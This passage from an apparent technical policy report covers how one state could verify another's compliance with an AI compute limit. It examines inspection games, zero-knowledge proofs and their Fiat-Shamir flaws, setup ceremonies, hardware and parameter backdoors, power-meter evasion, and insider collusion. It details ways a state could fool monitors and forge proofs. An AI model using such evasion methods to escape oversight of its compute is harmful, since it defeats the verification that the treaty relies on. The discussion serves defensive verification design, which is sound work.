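State B can also deter cheating by announcing a detection probability and committing to it. Inspections cost money, so if State B were sure that State A complied, it would be tempted to stop inspecting, and State A would then be tempted to cheat. Without a binding commitment, the likely outcome is that State B inspects just often enough for cheating to bring no average gain, and State A cheats some of the time. But if State B binds itself to a detection probability slightly above $g/(g+c)$, State A does best to comply every time. Game theorists call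 this *inspector leadership*.

In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. An inspector who commits to a random schedule inspects with the same probabilities as one who does not, but the inspected side complies as long as inspections remain. An annual quota could therefore be risky for State B, because if State A sees that State B has used its last visit, it can cheat without fear of inspection until the new year. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the idea of commitment to inspections that can give false alarms. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected side will still comply if it knows the procedures in advance.

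State B should announce the odds and the rules but keep each draw unpredictable. Alimoğlu's attackers nearly always passed when they could aim at a fixed public threshold, but they did worse when the threshold depended on answers the checker had not yet drawn. After State A has committed to its log, the two states could choose records by combining random numbers as described earlier. State A would then also know that State B was not picking records to spy on it.

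State B cannot observe how much State A values the prize, so a rate that it estimates is just high enough to deter cheating may be too low. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the inspector a further aim besides deterrence, which is to maximize the probability of detecting any cheating that still occurs and to detect it as soon as possible. Since extra checks of records are cheap, State B has good reason to do more of them than its estimate of $g$ requires.

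## Using cryptographic proofs and reading what they guarantee

When State B samples records, some machine has to read State A's secrets. Cryptographic proofs could let State A show that its records meet a condition without revealing them to anyone. These proofs can have an error rate of, for example, one in a trillion, which is lower than any physical inspection could achieve. But that rate applies only to the exact statement State A proves, so State B has to know what the statement leaves out.

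### Forty rounds of questions

An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) requires the proof to be complete, and to be sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. A protocol's *soundness error* is the highest probability with which any cheating strategy can succeed.

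Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, illustrates this with a pair of networks. Suppose State A claims that two network diagrams differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the machines would turn one into the other. State B cannot try every relabelling, so it tests the claim with questions:

1. State B secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels and sends State A the result.
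2. State A replies with the diagram it thinks State B picked.
3. State B accepts the answer if it matches the coin.

If the diagrams differ in structure, State A can always answer correctly. If they differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin flip, so State A has to guess and the soundness error is one half.

State B then repeats the test with a fresh coin each time. A cheating State A has to guess correctly in every round, so after 40 independent rounds the soundness error is

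$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13},$$

or about one in a trillion. State B does not need to trust State A's computers or know what programs they run. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it only has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. If State A can predict the coins, the soundness error rises to one.

If State B follows the rules, the exchange is also *zero-knowledge*, because State A only tells State B things that State B already knew. But State B could cheat by sending a diagram that its spies had intercepted, and State A's answer would reveal which network the diagram belonged to. More elaborate protocols protect against a cheating verifier, and State A should insist on one.

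Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* extended zero-knowledge to any statement whose written proof a computer can check quickly, including statements about State A's logs. Vadhan explains their method with locked boxes. State A claims that it can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. It swaps the colours at random and locks each point's colour in a separate box. State B picks a link, and State A opens only the two boxes at its ends. State B sees two different colours but learns nothing else about the colouring, because State A chose the swap at random. In a real protocol, commitments replace the boxes.

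If no valid colouring exists, at least one link has matching ends. In a network with 1,000 links, State B might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that link in each round. At those odds, it would need about 27,700 rounds to bring the soundness error down to one in a trillion. This is the sampling problem from the previous section, with one false record in 1,000. Vadhan describes later ways of writing proofs so that a verifier reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is.

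### Which kind of soundness a treaty needs

Cryptographers distinguish *proofs*, which are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, from *arguments*, which are sound only against a prover with limited power. In an argument, convincing evidence for a false statement may exist, but finding it would take more computation than anyone could do.

The choice of commitment affects whether State B can have a proof or only an argument. A commitment can be impossible to alter or impossible to read, however much computing power either state has, but Vadhan explains that it cannot be both. If State A can never alter its commitments, State B can have a proof, but may one day have enough computing power to read State A's secrets. If State B can never read the commitments, State A's secrets are permanently safe, but State B has only an argument.

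An argument with a wide safety margin would usually suit a treaty better. State A would have to forge any false evidence before State B checks it, so computing power that State A acquires twenty years later wouldn't help. But State B can keep its archive and attack it for decades. The commitments to the log need more care because they have to resist alteration for as long as State B may ask to see old records.

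A treaty also needs *knowledge soundness*. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, described a zero-knowledge proof as strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it. Plain soundness covers only the truth of the statement. Suppose State A sends State B a hash and then proves that "a log with this hash exists and contains no forbidden run". A log can be much longer than its hash, so an enormous number of logs share each hash, even though nobody can find two of them. Some of those logs almost certainly contain no forbidden run. The statement is therefore almost certainly true even if State A is cheating, and plain soundness gives State B no protection.

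With knowledge soundness, State A can succeed only if it has such a log. More exactly, if a prover succeeds more often than a small *knowledge error* allows, an efficient procedure could extract the log from the prover. The extracted log must be the one State A hashed, because otherwise State A would have found two files with the same hash.

State B also has to set the error rate for all the proofs together. If State A submits 1,000 proofs a day for ten years, each with a soundness error of one in a trillion, the chance that any false proof passes is at most about four in a million. This bound assumes that State B sees every attempt.

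### What changes without a live verifier

State B might not want to send a fresh challenge for every proof, and its allies might want to check the proofs for themselves. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the need for a live verifier. The prover hashes everything the verifier would have seen so far and uses the result as the next challenge (Arnon and Yogev, 2025, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*). State A can then send a complete proof in one message, and anybody can recompute the challenges to check it. The transform works only for protocols with public challenges, so it would not work for the diagram test above, which depends on State B keeping its coin secret.

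Most modern proof systems for long computations use this transform. They are known as *SNARKs*, short for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge.

Removing the verifier also gives a cheat unlimited private attempts. Suppose a live protocol asks 40 yes-or-no questions at once, and a cheating State A has a one in a trillion chance of being able to answer them all. If it fails, State B sees the failure. After the transform, State A can calculate the questions itself, and if it can't answer them, it can change its opening message slightly and calculate a new set. This removes the deterrent for a covert adversary, which would never risk a failure in front of State B.

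If the soundness error is $\varepsilon$ and State A makes $Q$ private attempts, its chance of producing a forgery is roughly $Q\varepsilon$, as long as $Q\varepsilon$ is well below one. Justin Thaler reports in a16z crypto's *SNARK Security and Performance* that computing just under $2^{64}$ hashes on graphics chips cost $45,000 in January 2020. At that price, the trillion or so attempts needed here would cost less than one cent if each took a single hash.

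Designers therefore use much smaller error rates, which they express in *bits of security*. In a system with 80 bits, an attacker that computes $2^k$ hashes has a chance of about $2^{k-80}$ of forging a proof. Thaler's figures from around 2022 suggest that Bitcoin miners together computed $2^{80}$ hashes every two hours, for less than $1.6 million. A state that spent $1 billion at the same price could compute at least $2^{89}$ hashes, and the threat model allows State A several times that budget.

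| Security level | Chance that a $1 billion attack forges a proof |
|---|---|
| 80 bits | Near certainty |
| 100 bits | 1 in 1,700 |
| 128 bits | 1 in 450 billion |

Thaler recommends at least 100 bits of security for commercial systems, or 128 if they rest on non-standard assumptions. State B should start at 128. A one in 1,700 chance of State A forging a proof would meet State B's 90% detection standard, but if hashing became 1,000 times cheaper, the same budget would raise that chance to about 45%. Designers also tend to overestimate security levels. Experts first estimated that the hash function SHA-1 had 80 bits of security, then found that it had only about 60.

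The stated security level can also depend on a conjecture. Thaler describes a commercial system that claimed 80 bits of security, 48 from random checks and 32 from extra work the prover had to do for each attempt. The 48-bit figure depended on the conjecture that no attack was better than the best one known. Mathematicians had proved less than 24 of those bits, which would leave the whole system with under 56.

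Repeating a protocol to reduce the error can also be less effective after the transform. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* covers a broad class of protocols with several rounds of challenges. For a single copy, the knowledge error grows only in proportion to the number of private attempts. When the prover runs many copies in parallel, an attacker can do much better by working on one round at a time. Suppose 40 copies of a protocol with two challenges have a combined error of $2^{-100}$ in live use. With $2^{60}$ attempts, proportional growth would raise this to $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. By the paper's formula, the attack on parallel copies would raise it to about $2^{-23}$, or one in eight million. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020) shows that quantum computers would make private attempts even more powerful.

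State A and State B could avoid most of these problems by running the proof interactively. They will already be exchanging random numbers to choose which records to sample. If they draw each challenge jointly after State A has committed to its message, State A gets one attempt per draw and State B sees every failure. Commercial systems use the transform because they have thousands of verifiers who can't all take part, but a treaty between two states has only a few. An interactive proof is less useful for persuading allies, because they would have to trust that the states had drawn the challenges fairly.

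### Valid proofs of false statements

Even a high security level depends on the transform being safe. Cryptographers have proved this only for an idealised hash function whose outputs are truly random. Real hash functions are short public programs, and Arnon and Yogev write that nearly all SNARK-based systems rely on the assumption that the idealised result also holds for real hash functions.

For decades, the known counterexamples were protocols that researchers had designed to fail. At the CRYPTO conference in 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov presented one that affected a family of practical protocols already in use. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), they showed that for any hash function the designers choose, a computation built around that function exists for which the transformed system accepts a false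 result. The flaw arises because the computation can include the hash function that sets the challenges, so it does not occur when a live verifier chooses the challenges at random.

Experts disagreed about how much this matters. Arnon and Yogev called the result "particularly alarming" because some of the affected systems protect blockchain networks. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considered the situations where the attack works still "highly contrived". He did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, but he concluded that nobody can now give a general proof that the transform is secure.

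One proposed remedy was to ban computations that can evaluate the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical, because hash functions are designed to be simple and proof systems are meant to handle complex programs. They propose making the prover solve a puzzle before it can calculate each challenge. The puzzle has to take more work than the computation being proved, so that computation cannot include solving it. They proved that this blocks the known type of attack for three-message protocols in an idealised model, but they do not rule out other attacks on real hash functions.

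Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to systems that first translate a program into the mathematical statement to be proved. An attacker who controls the program may be able to break such a system. Fenzi also found that calculating the first challenge from the translated statement instead of the program defends against the attack.

For a treaty, it therefore matters who writes the program. If State A proves that its own training code produced a certain result, State A controls the program, as the attacker does in these papers. But if it proves the total of the entries in a log, both states can agree beforehand on a short program that adds them.

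Researchers are also checking soundness proofs by computer. The machine-checked proof for GKR, the protocol at the centre of the 2025 attack, covers only the live version with truly random challenges. It does not cover the transformed version or whether the software draws its challenges correctly. A buyer who saw only the words "machine-checked soundness" might assume the proof covered the product as sold.

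### From a valid proof to a compliant state

Even a perfect proof system shows only that a formal statement about numbers and files is true, while the treaty covers chips, buildings and people.

In the kind of system that *zkComposer* (2026) describes, a company commits to a model's weights, answers a query, and proves that the committed model produced the answer. The proof does not show that the same model answers other customers, or that the company ever used it for anything else. The company could run another model alongside it, and every proof about the committed one would remain valid. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a 2026 finding that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little computation.

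*zkComposer* reports that generating such a proof takes substantially more computation than running the model. State A could more easily prove a statement about its log and leave State B to test individual entries by re-running them.

Suppose State A keeps one log for a year of twelve 30-day months. Entry $i$ records $c_i$ chip-hours of work and, if the work was training, the model $m_i$ that it trained. State A sends State B the hash $h$ of the log $L$, together with a list $D$ of the models whose training it declares. It reports 60 million chip-hours a month, or 720 million for the year. The violation size of 150,000 chip-months equals 108 million chip-hours. State A then proves that it knows a log $L$ for which

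$$H(L)=h,\qquad \sum_i c_i = 720\text{ million},\qquad \sum_{i:\,m_i=m} c_i < 108\text{ million for every } m \notin D.$$

The proof shows that State A has a log that matches its commitment and adds up to the reported total, and that no undeclared model in the log received enough training to break the agreement. State B learns this without seeing any entries. To conclude that State A complies, State B also has to accept all of the following.

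| What must also be true | How State A could cheat despite a valid proof | Evidence that State B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry describes work that really ran | Record training as inference | Re-execution of random entries |
| All training of one model appears under one name | Split a run between several names | Comparison of the weights at the start and end of each entry |
| The log includes all work on the declared chips | Train on chips that it reports as idle | Network taps and power meters |
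| State A controls no other chips | Train at a hidden site or abroad | Chip tracking and intelligence |
| State A cannot choose or predict which entries State B tests | Prepare only those entries honestly | Hashes received before a joint random draw |
| The monitors, guards and checking software work as intended | Tamper with a device or exploit a bug | Joint examination and random choice of devices |
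| The limit still matches the danger | Reach the same capability with less training | Regular review of the limit |

Some of this evidence is not yet available. Baker and colleagues list tests for code and data designed to fool re-execution among the unsolved research problems. Engineers also have to develop or identify suitable network taps, power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures.

Power meters are meant to help with the third row, but Kimpson and colleagues found that they help only a little. The energy a calculation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's clock speed, all of which State A controls. State A can make its declared work use less energy and put the savings toward other work. In a test on an NVIDIA A100 chip, they hid extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that an honest run might use. The hidden work used a low-precision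 format that they consider unsuitable for training a frontier model.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that if hidden work uses a format suited to training, a verifier who has a meter and knows the format of the declared work cannot rule out a hidden load of up to 66% of capacity. If State B could re-run the declared work to measure its energy use, this limit would fall to about 23%, but State B would also have to know the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can currently observe. If the 23% applied to all 100,000 declared chips, State A could complete the forbidden run in six and a half months. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to whole data centres, and State A may not be able to hide as much as their worst case allows. They also assume that the declared work ran, which the meter cannot confirm. State B would therefore need re-execution or proofs to check the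 declared work, and the meter to limit how much other work could be hidden.

The uncertainty in the table is much greater than the uncertainty in the proof, and raising the proof from 40 bits of security to 128 would not help State B find hidden chips. The proof also remains valid if an assumption fails, so State B's software would go on accepting State A's proofs every year while a hidden site was running.

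The proof still lets State B compare a reliable total with its own estimate of the chip-hours available, and limit re-execution to testing whether individual entries are true. When the proof passes, State B's inspectors should report that State A's log adds up to 720 million chip-hours and contains no undeclared run above the limit. They should not report that State A complies until they have assessed every row of the table.

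## Choosing parameters and hardware that neither side can backdoor

State A's proof about its log is not evidence if State A can forge proofs. Many proof systems rely on public numbers, called *parameters*, that someone generates in advance, and all proof systems run on chips that someone manufactures. Whoever generates the parameters or makes the chips could build in a secret weakness, or *backdoor*, that inspectors may be unable to find.

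### The secret behind the parameters

A *trusted setup* generates the parameters from secret numbers. In many SNARKs, the prover's claim becomes an equation between two polynomials. The two sides are equal everywhere if the claim is true, but at no more than $d$ points if it is false, where $d$ is their degree. The verifier therefore only has to compare them at one point $\tau$ that the prover does not know. With a degree of one million and about $2^{255}$ possible points, the chance that a false claim passes is less than one in $10^{70}$.

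The prover still has to calculate with $\tau$, so the parameters contain $\tau$, $\tau^2$, $\tau^3$ and so on in an encoded form that allows certain calculations but that nobody can in practice decode. A prover who knew $\tau$ could choose polynomials that match at that single point and so "prove" anything, including a made-up log total.

The digital currency Zcash uses such proofs to show that a hidden payment is legitimate. The company behind it, the Electric Coin Company, calls the secret "toxic waste" in *The Design of the Ceremony*. Anyone who held the secret could counterfeit the currency, but could not steal other people's money or see their payments.

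One trusted party could choose $\tau$, publish the parameters and delete the secret, but everybody else would have to take its word for the deletion. *Lite-PoT* (2025) describes a property that lets a group share the job: anyone can combine the encoded secret with a number of their own. After three participants have done this in turn, the secret is

$$\tau = \tau_1 \tau_2 \tau_3.$$

Each participant knows only one factor of the secret. *Why and How zk-SNARK Works* (2019) explains that participants can reconstruct the secret only if all of them collude, so one participant who deletes their factor protects everyone. The others can also check that each participant used the same number throughout, which matters because inconsistent numbers would make the parameters useless.

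### What public ceremonies could show

Zcash held its first setup *ceremony* in October 2016, with six participants in six places. Each removed the radios from a new computer that had never been online, then used it for the ceremony. They moved data on write-once discs, which left a permanent record of every message.

One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, objected that all six computers ran identical software and that he knew of nobody who had independently audited how the company built it. A backdoor in that software could have exposed all six factors at once. He also wrote that the participants could never prove to outsiders that they had not colluded. The company agreed that the six could have staged the event for the cameras. One of them had used a false name. According to *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man* (Locke, 2022), this was Snowden, the former National Security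 Agency (NSA) consultant and whistleblower.

Later ceremonies were larger and more varied. The Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports 87 contributions to one that ended in April 2018, including one from a participant who wrote his own software. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions to its 2023 ceremony. Many came from linked accounts under one person's control, so there were fewer independent participants. NCC Group's *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* points out that each extra contributor raises the chance that at least one is honest. However, contributors who run the same faulty program may all fail together, no matter how many there are.

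### A ceremony between rival states

Unlike the users of a digital currency, State B can take part itself. If it destroys its own factor, State A cannot reconstruct the secret, even if every other participant works for State A. State A also needs to take part if the agreement requires it to check State B's proofs. Any ally that State B may later want to convince should contribute too, since otherwise it has to trust at least one of the participants.

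Afterwards, each state can check that the final parameters include its contribution and that every later participant built on the previous contribution. It cannot check whether the others destroyed their factors, but destroying its own is enough to protect it.

State A might still bribe the State B staff member who handles the factor, so State B could send three teams with different computers and independently written software. If each team had a 10% chance of leaking its factor, and the leaks were independent, all three would leak in one ceremony in 1,000.

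State A faces a different danger. Badly formed parameters could make its proofs reveal its secrets. Researchers found this weakness in a payment scheme where the buyer generated the parameters. The buyer could learn something about the goods from the seller's proof before paying.

In *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs*, Abdolmaleki, Lipmaa and colleagues (2020) recall a 2016 result that a one-message proof cannot be both zero-knowledge and sound if a cheating prover chooses the parameters. In a zero-knowledge system, anyone who knows the setup secret could produce convincing proofs without State A's data, so a prover who chose the parameters could prove falsehoods the same way. But a system can protect State A's secrets even under bad parameters, as long as State B can rely on the setup for soundness. The two states should choose such a system, and State A should test the parameters before using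 them.

### When an honest ceremony is not enough

On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, found that anyone could have forged proofs without knowing the toxic waste. According to the Electric Coin Company (2019), the ceremony had followed a published paper that mistakenly called for extra values. With them, a cheat could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The company's software had left the extra values out of the parameters it distributed, but they were in the ceremony's public transcript.

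The company deleted the transcript and pretended the deletion was an accident. Four people knew the truth while they prepared a new proof system, which went live on 28 October 2018. The public learned of the flaw in February 2019, and the company found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Expert reviewers had missed the flaw for years, and the paper's construction had no dedicated security proof.

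Rival states could not count on such discretion, because if State A found a flaw first, it could say nothing and forge proofs for years. State B should therefore insist on a security proof for the exact setup procedure, and keep re-executing randomly chosen records even when every cryptographic proof passes.

Some proof systems need no secret setup. The sizes below are typical and vary with the statement and the security level.

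| Type of system | Setup | Typical proof size | Expected to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16, which Zcash adopted in 2018 | A ceremony with a separate stage for each statement | About 200 bytes | No |
| Systems with reusable parameters | One ceremony for many statements | Up to about 1 kilobyte | No |
| Halo 2 | No secret | Several kilobytes | No |
| Hash-based systems, such as STARKs | No secret | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Yes |

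Proof size matters on public blockchains because thousands of computers store and check each proof. It would matter little to two states, since 1,000 proofs a day at 100 kilobytes each would take up only 100 megabytes. A hash-based system is therefore the better choice for a treaty, provided that the states set its parameters using proven security bounds rather than conjectured ones.

A system without a secret setup can still have other flaws. Zcash's Orchard payment system, launched in May 2022, used Halo 2. It was Zcash's first without a trusted setup (Blockhead, *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork*, 2026). *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Hornby, with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, found a missing condition that let false inputs pass a check. He could use the flaw to create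 unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

Developers repaired the system within days, but it had been open to attack for four years. Because Orchard hides payments, nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone exploited the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone did, but they propose moving all the coins through a checkpoint that would count them.

State B could recover more easily from such a flaw if State A still had its logs, because State A could then prove the same statements again with the repaired system, using the hashes it had sent years before. An agreement should therefore not let State A delete a log just because a proof about it has passed.

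### Dual_EC_DRBG and Crypto AG

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006. It used two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an *elliptic curve*, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but hard to recover the number from the result. At each step, the generator held a secret number $s$, output most of $sQ$, and used $sP$ to make the next secret.

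Suppose that whoever chose the points made $P = eQ$ and kept the number $e$. They could then calculate

$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,$$

which gives the next secret and so all later output. The generator withheld 16 bits of each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out the danger in 2007. Their work showed that a backdoor was possible, without showing that anyone had $e$.

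The NSA had supplied the points. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Snowden suggested the agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST dropped the method the following year. Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an untrusted CRS*, cite the case as an example of parameter subversion and add that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million. RSA, which had made the method a default in one of its products, denied knowingly building in a backdoor. No public document contains $e$, so the evidence against the NSA consists of the design, the payment and the leaked files.

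The American company Juniper Networks also used Dual_EC in its firewalls, but with its own value of $Q$. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. Outside researchers compared old versions of the software and found that somebody had replaced Juniper's $Q$ in 2012. An attacker who had chosen the new value could have decrypted private connections for three years. Nobody has publicly proved who did it. Changing one number was enough to take over a potential backdoor, so the intruder did not need to design one.

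State A and State B could choose such constants by combining their random numbers, or by hashing an agreed public text, so that neither state could hide a relationship between the constants. Both states would also have to keep checking that the installed devices still contained the agreed constants.

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which chose it partly for its neutrality. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, citing internal histories of the intelligence services, that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had it sell machines whose codes they could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later in 2020 found that Swiss intelligence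 had known since 1993.

Many customers had the machines for decades without discovering what was wrong with them. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. A device from a neutral country is therefore no safer for State A than one from State B unless State A can establish who controls the supplier. The same applies to the third party in Cankaya's proposal, whose cluster repeats the work of the two states' own machines.

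### How much an inspection of chips can find

Baker and colleagues examine how states could secure every layer of a verification system, from the software down to the chip. At each layer, the makers would have to disclose the design, and others would have to confirm that the product matches it and test it for weaknesses. Software is the more manageable part. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, but some programs that keep tasks on the same machine separate have only tens of thousands.

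For a chip, State B has to show that the physical circuit matches the published design and that the design contains no backdoor. A laboratory can check the circuit by stripping the chip layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Modern chips can have as many as 100 layers, so to save time the laboratory could strip many copies to different depths at once, or examine only the part that handles security.

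State B can therefore test only a random sample. Suppose State A has altered 500 of its 100,000 chips, the most that State B can safely tolerate. If the laboratory always recognises an altered chip, State B must destroy about 600 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. If the laboratory recognises only one in ten, State B must destroy almost 6,000, and if it can't recognise any, no sample is large enough.

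Experts do not know how often a laboratory would succeed. The changes to the chemical treatment of silicon mentioned earlier are nearly undetectable with a microscope, but Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that targeted scans may reveal some subtle analogue alterations.

Even if every chip matches its design, a designer working for State A could understate the chip's speed. If all 100,000 chips ran 20% faster than declared, State A would gain the equivalent of 20,000 undeclared chips. State B could check the speed by comparing the chips with ones it already knows, or work it out from the scanned circuit and a measurement of the clock.

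Some flaws would be permanent, because manufacturers often burn a chip's first start-up instructions into it and no update can change them. With such a flaw, State B would have to stop accepting the chip's digital signatures or switch to another way of checking it.

*Duplicate devices* from different suppliers are another defence. Like the redundant clusters described earlier, they can expose a backdoor when their results disagree, unless the suppliers have coordinated. But comparing results would not catch a device that calculates correctly while leaking data.

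These difficulties favour the designs described earlier, in which each state relies on its own chips and watches what the other's chips send out. Baker and colleagues agree that State B has simpler options when it owns the equipment, because it can choose suppliers it trusts. But Cankaya warns that making even one complex component trustworthy to one country can take years. A network tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and securing that processor's supply chain requires expensive infrastructure. A state without advanced chip plants would have to limit its own part of the system to simple circuits.

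### How long each protection has to last

Almost all practical cryptography relies on the unproven assumption that some calculation is too hard to carry out. Whether State A and State B can accept such an assumption depends on how long they need it to hold.

| Property | How long it must hold | Can it rest on an unproven assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of a proof | Until State B has checked it | Yes, with a wide margin |
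| Secrecy of the setup secret | While State B accepts new proofs that use the parameters | Yes, if the states can replace the parameters in time |
| Binding of a commitment | While State B can challenge the record, perhaps 10 years | Yes, with renewal |
| Secrecy of State A's data | While the data matter, perhaps 25 years or more | Preferably not |

The first three can rest on assumptions because State B can react when an assumption starts to look weak, for instance by refusing further proofs of that type. But State A cannot take back data that State B has already copied.

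State A should therefore choose the kind of commitment described earlier that State B can never read, and its proofs should hide its data equally well. Adding a long random string to each record before hashing it prevents State B from testing guesses about the contents. Cankaya's design goes further and doesn't let confidential data leave the facility, even in encrypted form.

Commitments can stay binding after the hash function that made them becomes insecure. While the old function is still secure, State A hashes each stored record again with a new one. Any record it produces after that must match both hashes. The old function prevents State A from switching records during the renewal, and the new one prevents it from switching them later.

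Quantum computers are the most predictable threat to these assumptions. A large enough one could calculate $\tau$ from the published parameters, so the ceremony would no longer protect State B even if every participant had been honest. It could also break the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that protect most network traffic. Good hash functions would lose only part of their safety margin.

The estimated number of quantum bits, or *qubits*, needed to break a common type of RSA key fell about twentyfold in six years, with no change in the assumed hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that it would take 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than one million running for less than a week. No published machine comes close to that size.

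In August 2024, NIST published three standards for cryptography that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. Under a draft plan from November 2024, NIST would discourage the most common RSA and elliptic-curve strengths after 2030 and disallow these older methods after 2035. The NSA aims to finish moving national security systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2035. None of the three standards covers zero-knowledge proofs, so the two states would have to agree on a proof system themselves.

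Those dates are too late for data that State A sends today. When a secret must last $x$ years and replacing the cryptography takes $y$ years, State A is exposed if a capable quantum computer arrives within $x + y$ years. If the secret must last 25 years and the replacement takes five, State A would have to rule out such a computer until the mid-2050s.

After Dual_EC, a rival of the United States may also hesitate to rely on a NIST standard. For commitments, each state can name a hash function it trusts, and State A can send both hashes of every record. To alter a record later, State A would have to find a replacement that matches both hashes, so State B is safe as long as either function is secure.

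## Guarding against collusion by insiders

Every defence described so far depends on people, such as those who guard the monitors, carry chips to the laboratory and sign the report. State A may find it easier to recruit one of them than to break a hash function. An insider may work at the inspected site, for the inspectorate or for a company that supplies equipment. Any of these insiders can help a state cheat, but may also know enough to expose the cheating.

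| Insider | How they could help State A cheat | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the inspected site | Run unrecorded work or tamper with a monitor | Work that State A never declared |
| Staff of the inspectorate | Leak which records State B will pick, or overlook a broken seal | Bribes and pressure from State A |
| Suppliers | Weaken a device or deliver chips off the books | Secret orders and unexplained design changes |

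### Why duties have to be separated across states

Companies protect themselves against dishonest staff by *separating duties*. One employee requests a payment, another approves it and a third checks the accounts, so a thief needs two accomplices. If each employee independently has a one in 10 chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in 1,000.

That calculation fails when the employer orders the fraud. If State A tells all three employees to cheat, the chance that they collude is roughly the chance that State A decides to cheat. Extra signatures from State A's ministries, regulators or companies add little protection for the same reason. To guard against this, at least one person whose cooperation the fraud requires has to answer to another state.

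### How Russia defeated its doping controls

The fullest public record of a state defeating a verification system from within comes from sport. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets common rules but relies on national bodies to apply them. In Russia these were the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) and the country's only WADA-accredited laboratory, in Moscow. Their duties were formally separate. The laboratory was supposed to see only numbered bottles, while RUSADA knew which athlete each number belonged to.

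The Court of Arbitration for Sport's 2020 award in *WADA v. RUSADA* describes how officials got around the anonymity of athletes' samples. When a first test suggested doping, a go-between gave RUSADA the bottle number and got the athlete's name. The deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he did, the laboratory reported a negative result to WADA and falsified its records to match.

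McLaren (2016) investigated for WADA and concluded in *The Independent Person 2nd Report* that the Ministry of Sport, RUSADA, the national training centre and the Moscow laboratory had conspired with the Federal Security Service (FSB) between 2011 and 2015. He identified more than 1,000 athletes who had taken part or benefited. According to Rappler, the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was also an FSB agent whose job included reporting on WADA's activities, while WADA was relying on his laboratory's test results.

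At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff and their accomplices swapped Russian athletes' urine samples. Anti-doping rules divide each athlete's urine between an A bottle and a B bottle so that a second test can confirm the first, but the Sochi laboratory held both bottles. At night, staff passed the bottles through a hole in the wall of the secure area, and accomplices in the next room replaced the contents with clean urine.

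Rodchenkov revealed the scheme in the American press in May 2016. He had helped to run it, so investigators could not simply take his word, and none of the witnesses McLaren interviewed had seen anyone remove the bottle caps. Cyclingnews' *Codename Duchess* reports that the investigators relied on forensic evidence because of the "level of fear among direct witnesses". That evidence came from three kinds of test:

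- Two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA.
- Samples from three other medal winners had salt levels that no human body could produce.
- Among 44 samples that investigators examined, the B bottles of 12 medal winners had scratches inside their caps.

The conspirators had rehearsed the exchange at a student games in 2013, and after Sochi the Moscow laboratory made it a monthly routine. McLaren found that they refined their methods in response to WADA's rule changes and surprise visits. State B should expect State A to adapt in the same way, and a check that never changes would give State A years to practise against it.

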